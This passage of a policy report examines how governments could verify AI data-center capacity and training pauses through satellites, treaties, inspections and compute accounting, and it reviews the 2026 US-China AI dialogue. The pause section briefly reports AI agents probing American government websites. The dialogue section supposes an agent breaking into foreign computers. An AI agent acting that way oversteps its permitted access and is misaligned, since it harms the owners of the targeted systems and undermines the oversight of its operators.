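- **AI inspections can reveal more.** An inspector can measure a container of uranium without learning how to design a bomb, but close inspection of a training run can expose methods worth copying.

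Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no forbidden training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors accept similarly limited access at some sensitive plants, though the tools for doing this with AI are at an early stage.

### Monitoring during an open race

In an open race, a government wants to know how fast its rival's capacity is growing. No rule limits that capacity, so the government doesn't need proof of a violation and can tolerate moderate errors.

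The record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, so an error of a factor of 1.4 in a power estimate is equivalent to about five months of growth, and a factor of 2 to about ten months. Five months of uncertainty may matter little to a government deciding how many data centers to approve or how much to spend on chips. It would matter more if the gap between the two sides were smaller than the error. The growth rate is based on American sites, and Chinese sites may be growing at a different rate.

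Scher and Thiergart note that an international agreement might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead. Satellite images could help the US government judge whether that policy was working, because large new sites in China would show that the controls hadn't stopped China from building. Export control officers would also want to know whether those sites held smuggled Nvidia chips, but customs records and informants are better sources for that.

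### Monitoring during a pause

A pause in construction is fairly easy to check. In January 2025 Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin but kept building the first. Cranes, cleared ground and unfinished frames change visibly during construction, so a series of images can show that they have stopped changing. The Sentinel-2 satellites cover most land every five days. If clouds block two passes out of three, analysts get a usable picture about every 15 days and could probably recognize a halt within a month or two.

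Images couldn't have shown why Microsoft halted work. The company said it was reviewing the project's scope and design as technology changed, but the site would have looked much the same if Microsoft had run short of money or signed an agreement to stop. A pause is also harder to check once a building has a roof, because crews can keep installing equipment indoors.

Computing power can keep growing after construction stops. An operator could replace old chips with newer ones inside a finished building, and delivery trucks might be the only sign visible from outside. At the recent rate of improvement at the largest sites, a complete replacement could provide about 40% more computing power for each year between the two generations of chips, with no increase in electricity or cooling.

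A halt to training is harder still to detect from outside. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents had probed American government websites. Other computing continued. The company rents large amounts of capacity, and a rival watching Abilene would have seen a campus whose chips could have been doing many different jobs.

If OpenAI had left its training chips idle, a meter or thermal images might have revealed the drop in load. But chips are expensive, so the company had good reason to use them to serve ChatGPT users or for work the pause didn't cover, which could have kept the load nearly the same. Even a drop wouldn't have proved that OpenAI had paused training, because a site also uses less power during maintenance. A rival government would mostly have had to rely on OpenAI's own account, unless it had a source inside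 the company.

Governments that wanted a pause they could check from outside would have to choose one with a larger physical effect, such as disconnecting whole buildings from their power supply. Stopped fans and cold transformers on repeated satellite passes would be good evidence that a building was off, as long as it had no hidden supply. At Abilene, switching off four of the eight buildings would remove half the site's capacity, including chips that were serving users. A government might accept that during an emergency, but it is a lot to lose in order to stop one training run.

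### Monitoring under a treaty

If a treaty required states to declare every AI data center above 10 MW, satellite analysts could compare the list with their own map and investigate any site that was missing. A state would struggle to explain a large undeclared campus with a substation and rows of chillers. Wasil and colleagues describe challenge inspections, similar to those in the treaty banning chemical weapons, which a state can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. Satellite images would help justify such a request and would reduce pointless visits.

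The analysts could still miss small or disguised sites, so the treaty might also need inspections of chip factories. Inspectors could then compare the chips produced with the chips in declared buildings. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a factory's size and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, would limit how many chips it could make.

A violation at a declared site could leave the outside of the building unchanged. Scher and Thiergart describe checking such sites through "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of every job its chips perform, and inspectors verify the entries, partly by rerunning some of the jobs in a facility that both governments trust. The site passes if the chip time left unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden training run.

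Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a site's computing time. A site with one million H100e has 720 million H100e-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors could verify 95% of that time, the remaining 36 million H100e-hours would be enough for about 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed, more than the estimate of about 6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. To keep the unexplained computing below 10²⁵ operations a month, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of the time.

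Satellites couldn't meet these requirements, because an outside power estimate with a 40% error can't help close an account to within half a percent. Inspectors would need power meters inside the site, as Baker and colleagues propose. They would also need a good model of how much power each type of job should use, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

### Does good monitoring discourage negotiation?

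One could argue that a government with good satellites has less reason to negotiate. If Washington can already count China's largest data centers, a Chinese declaration is worth less to it, while admitting Chinese inspectors to American sites would still expose valuable secrets. The argument applies even more strongly to Beijing, because it already learns much from American public records.

The counterargument is that governments sign agreements only when they expect to catch serious cheating. Scher and Thiergart say effective verification could be a "catalyst" for agreements on AI, as it has been in other fields. American and Soviet history gives this some support. The two countries first agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count, after about a decade of satellite reconnaissance.

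The 1972 US-Soviet agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't count, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to a single missile. A treaty that limited only the power use satellites could detect might similarly push competition toward more efficient chips and better algorithms. It could still be worth having if large sites were the main concern.

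Whether monitoring is good enough depends on what the treaty forbids. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, proposed in the 1980s that a country should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond. A hidden site with 100,000 H100e is at the upper end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think observers can't rule out. Under a treaty that limited each country's total capacity, such a site would probably be a minor violation, since it would have only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Under a ban on frontier training, it could be decisive, because in 90 days at 40% of peak speed it could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than it took to train Grok 4.

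Good outside monitoring therefore makes a limit on large data centers easier to agree on and reduces the need for declarations under it. It helps much less with a ban on particular kinds of training, because each side would still need the other's cooperation to catch even serious cheating. A government mainly worried about what its rival might train would be making a mistake if it negotiated only a limit on data centers because that is easier to check.

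### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China called it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments said they would discuss risks and benefits, hold another exchange in or by November, and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Neither quoted statement mentions data center declarations or inspections.

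The incident channel is a form of cooperative reporting that covers events rather than capacity. In late September, the Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the two governments hadn't specified which incidents would justify using the channel, what information they would share or when the channel would start. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Triolo says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

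By 11 November the plans were a little more definite. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports similar aims for the talks in Shenzhen later that month, including human control of AI and a direct channel for incidents. Sharing testing methods might eventually help the two countries judge each other's test results, but it wouldn't show either country which models the other had tested.

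Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing, or of how they would apply to the two countries.

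Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellites wouldn't help, because a command center looks the same from above whether an officer or a computer makes the final decision.

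By late November, the dialogue had produced no public arrangement for reporting computing capacity or verifying its use. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. To enforce such rules, Washington can demand customer records from companies it regulates. This gives it some information about Chinese computing abroad without Beijing's agreement, but not about sites inside China.

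The incident channel could still lead to further agreements. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed their first limits on missiles. But both agreements came out of the same negotiations, so the order doesn't show that one caused the other. The domestic reporting systems that Triolo describes could also help with declarations later, if governments required companies to report their chips and data centers as well as incidents.

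Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit may be about the most the relationship can support, VOA reports. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, but that talks could still help both governments understand the risks.
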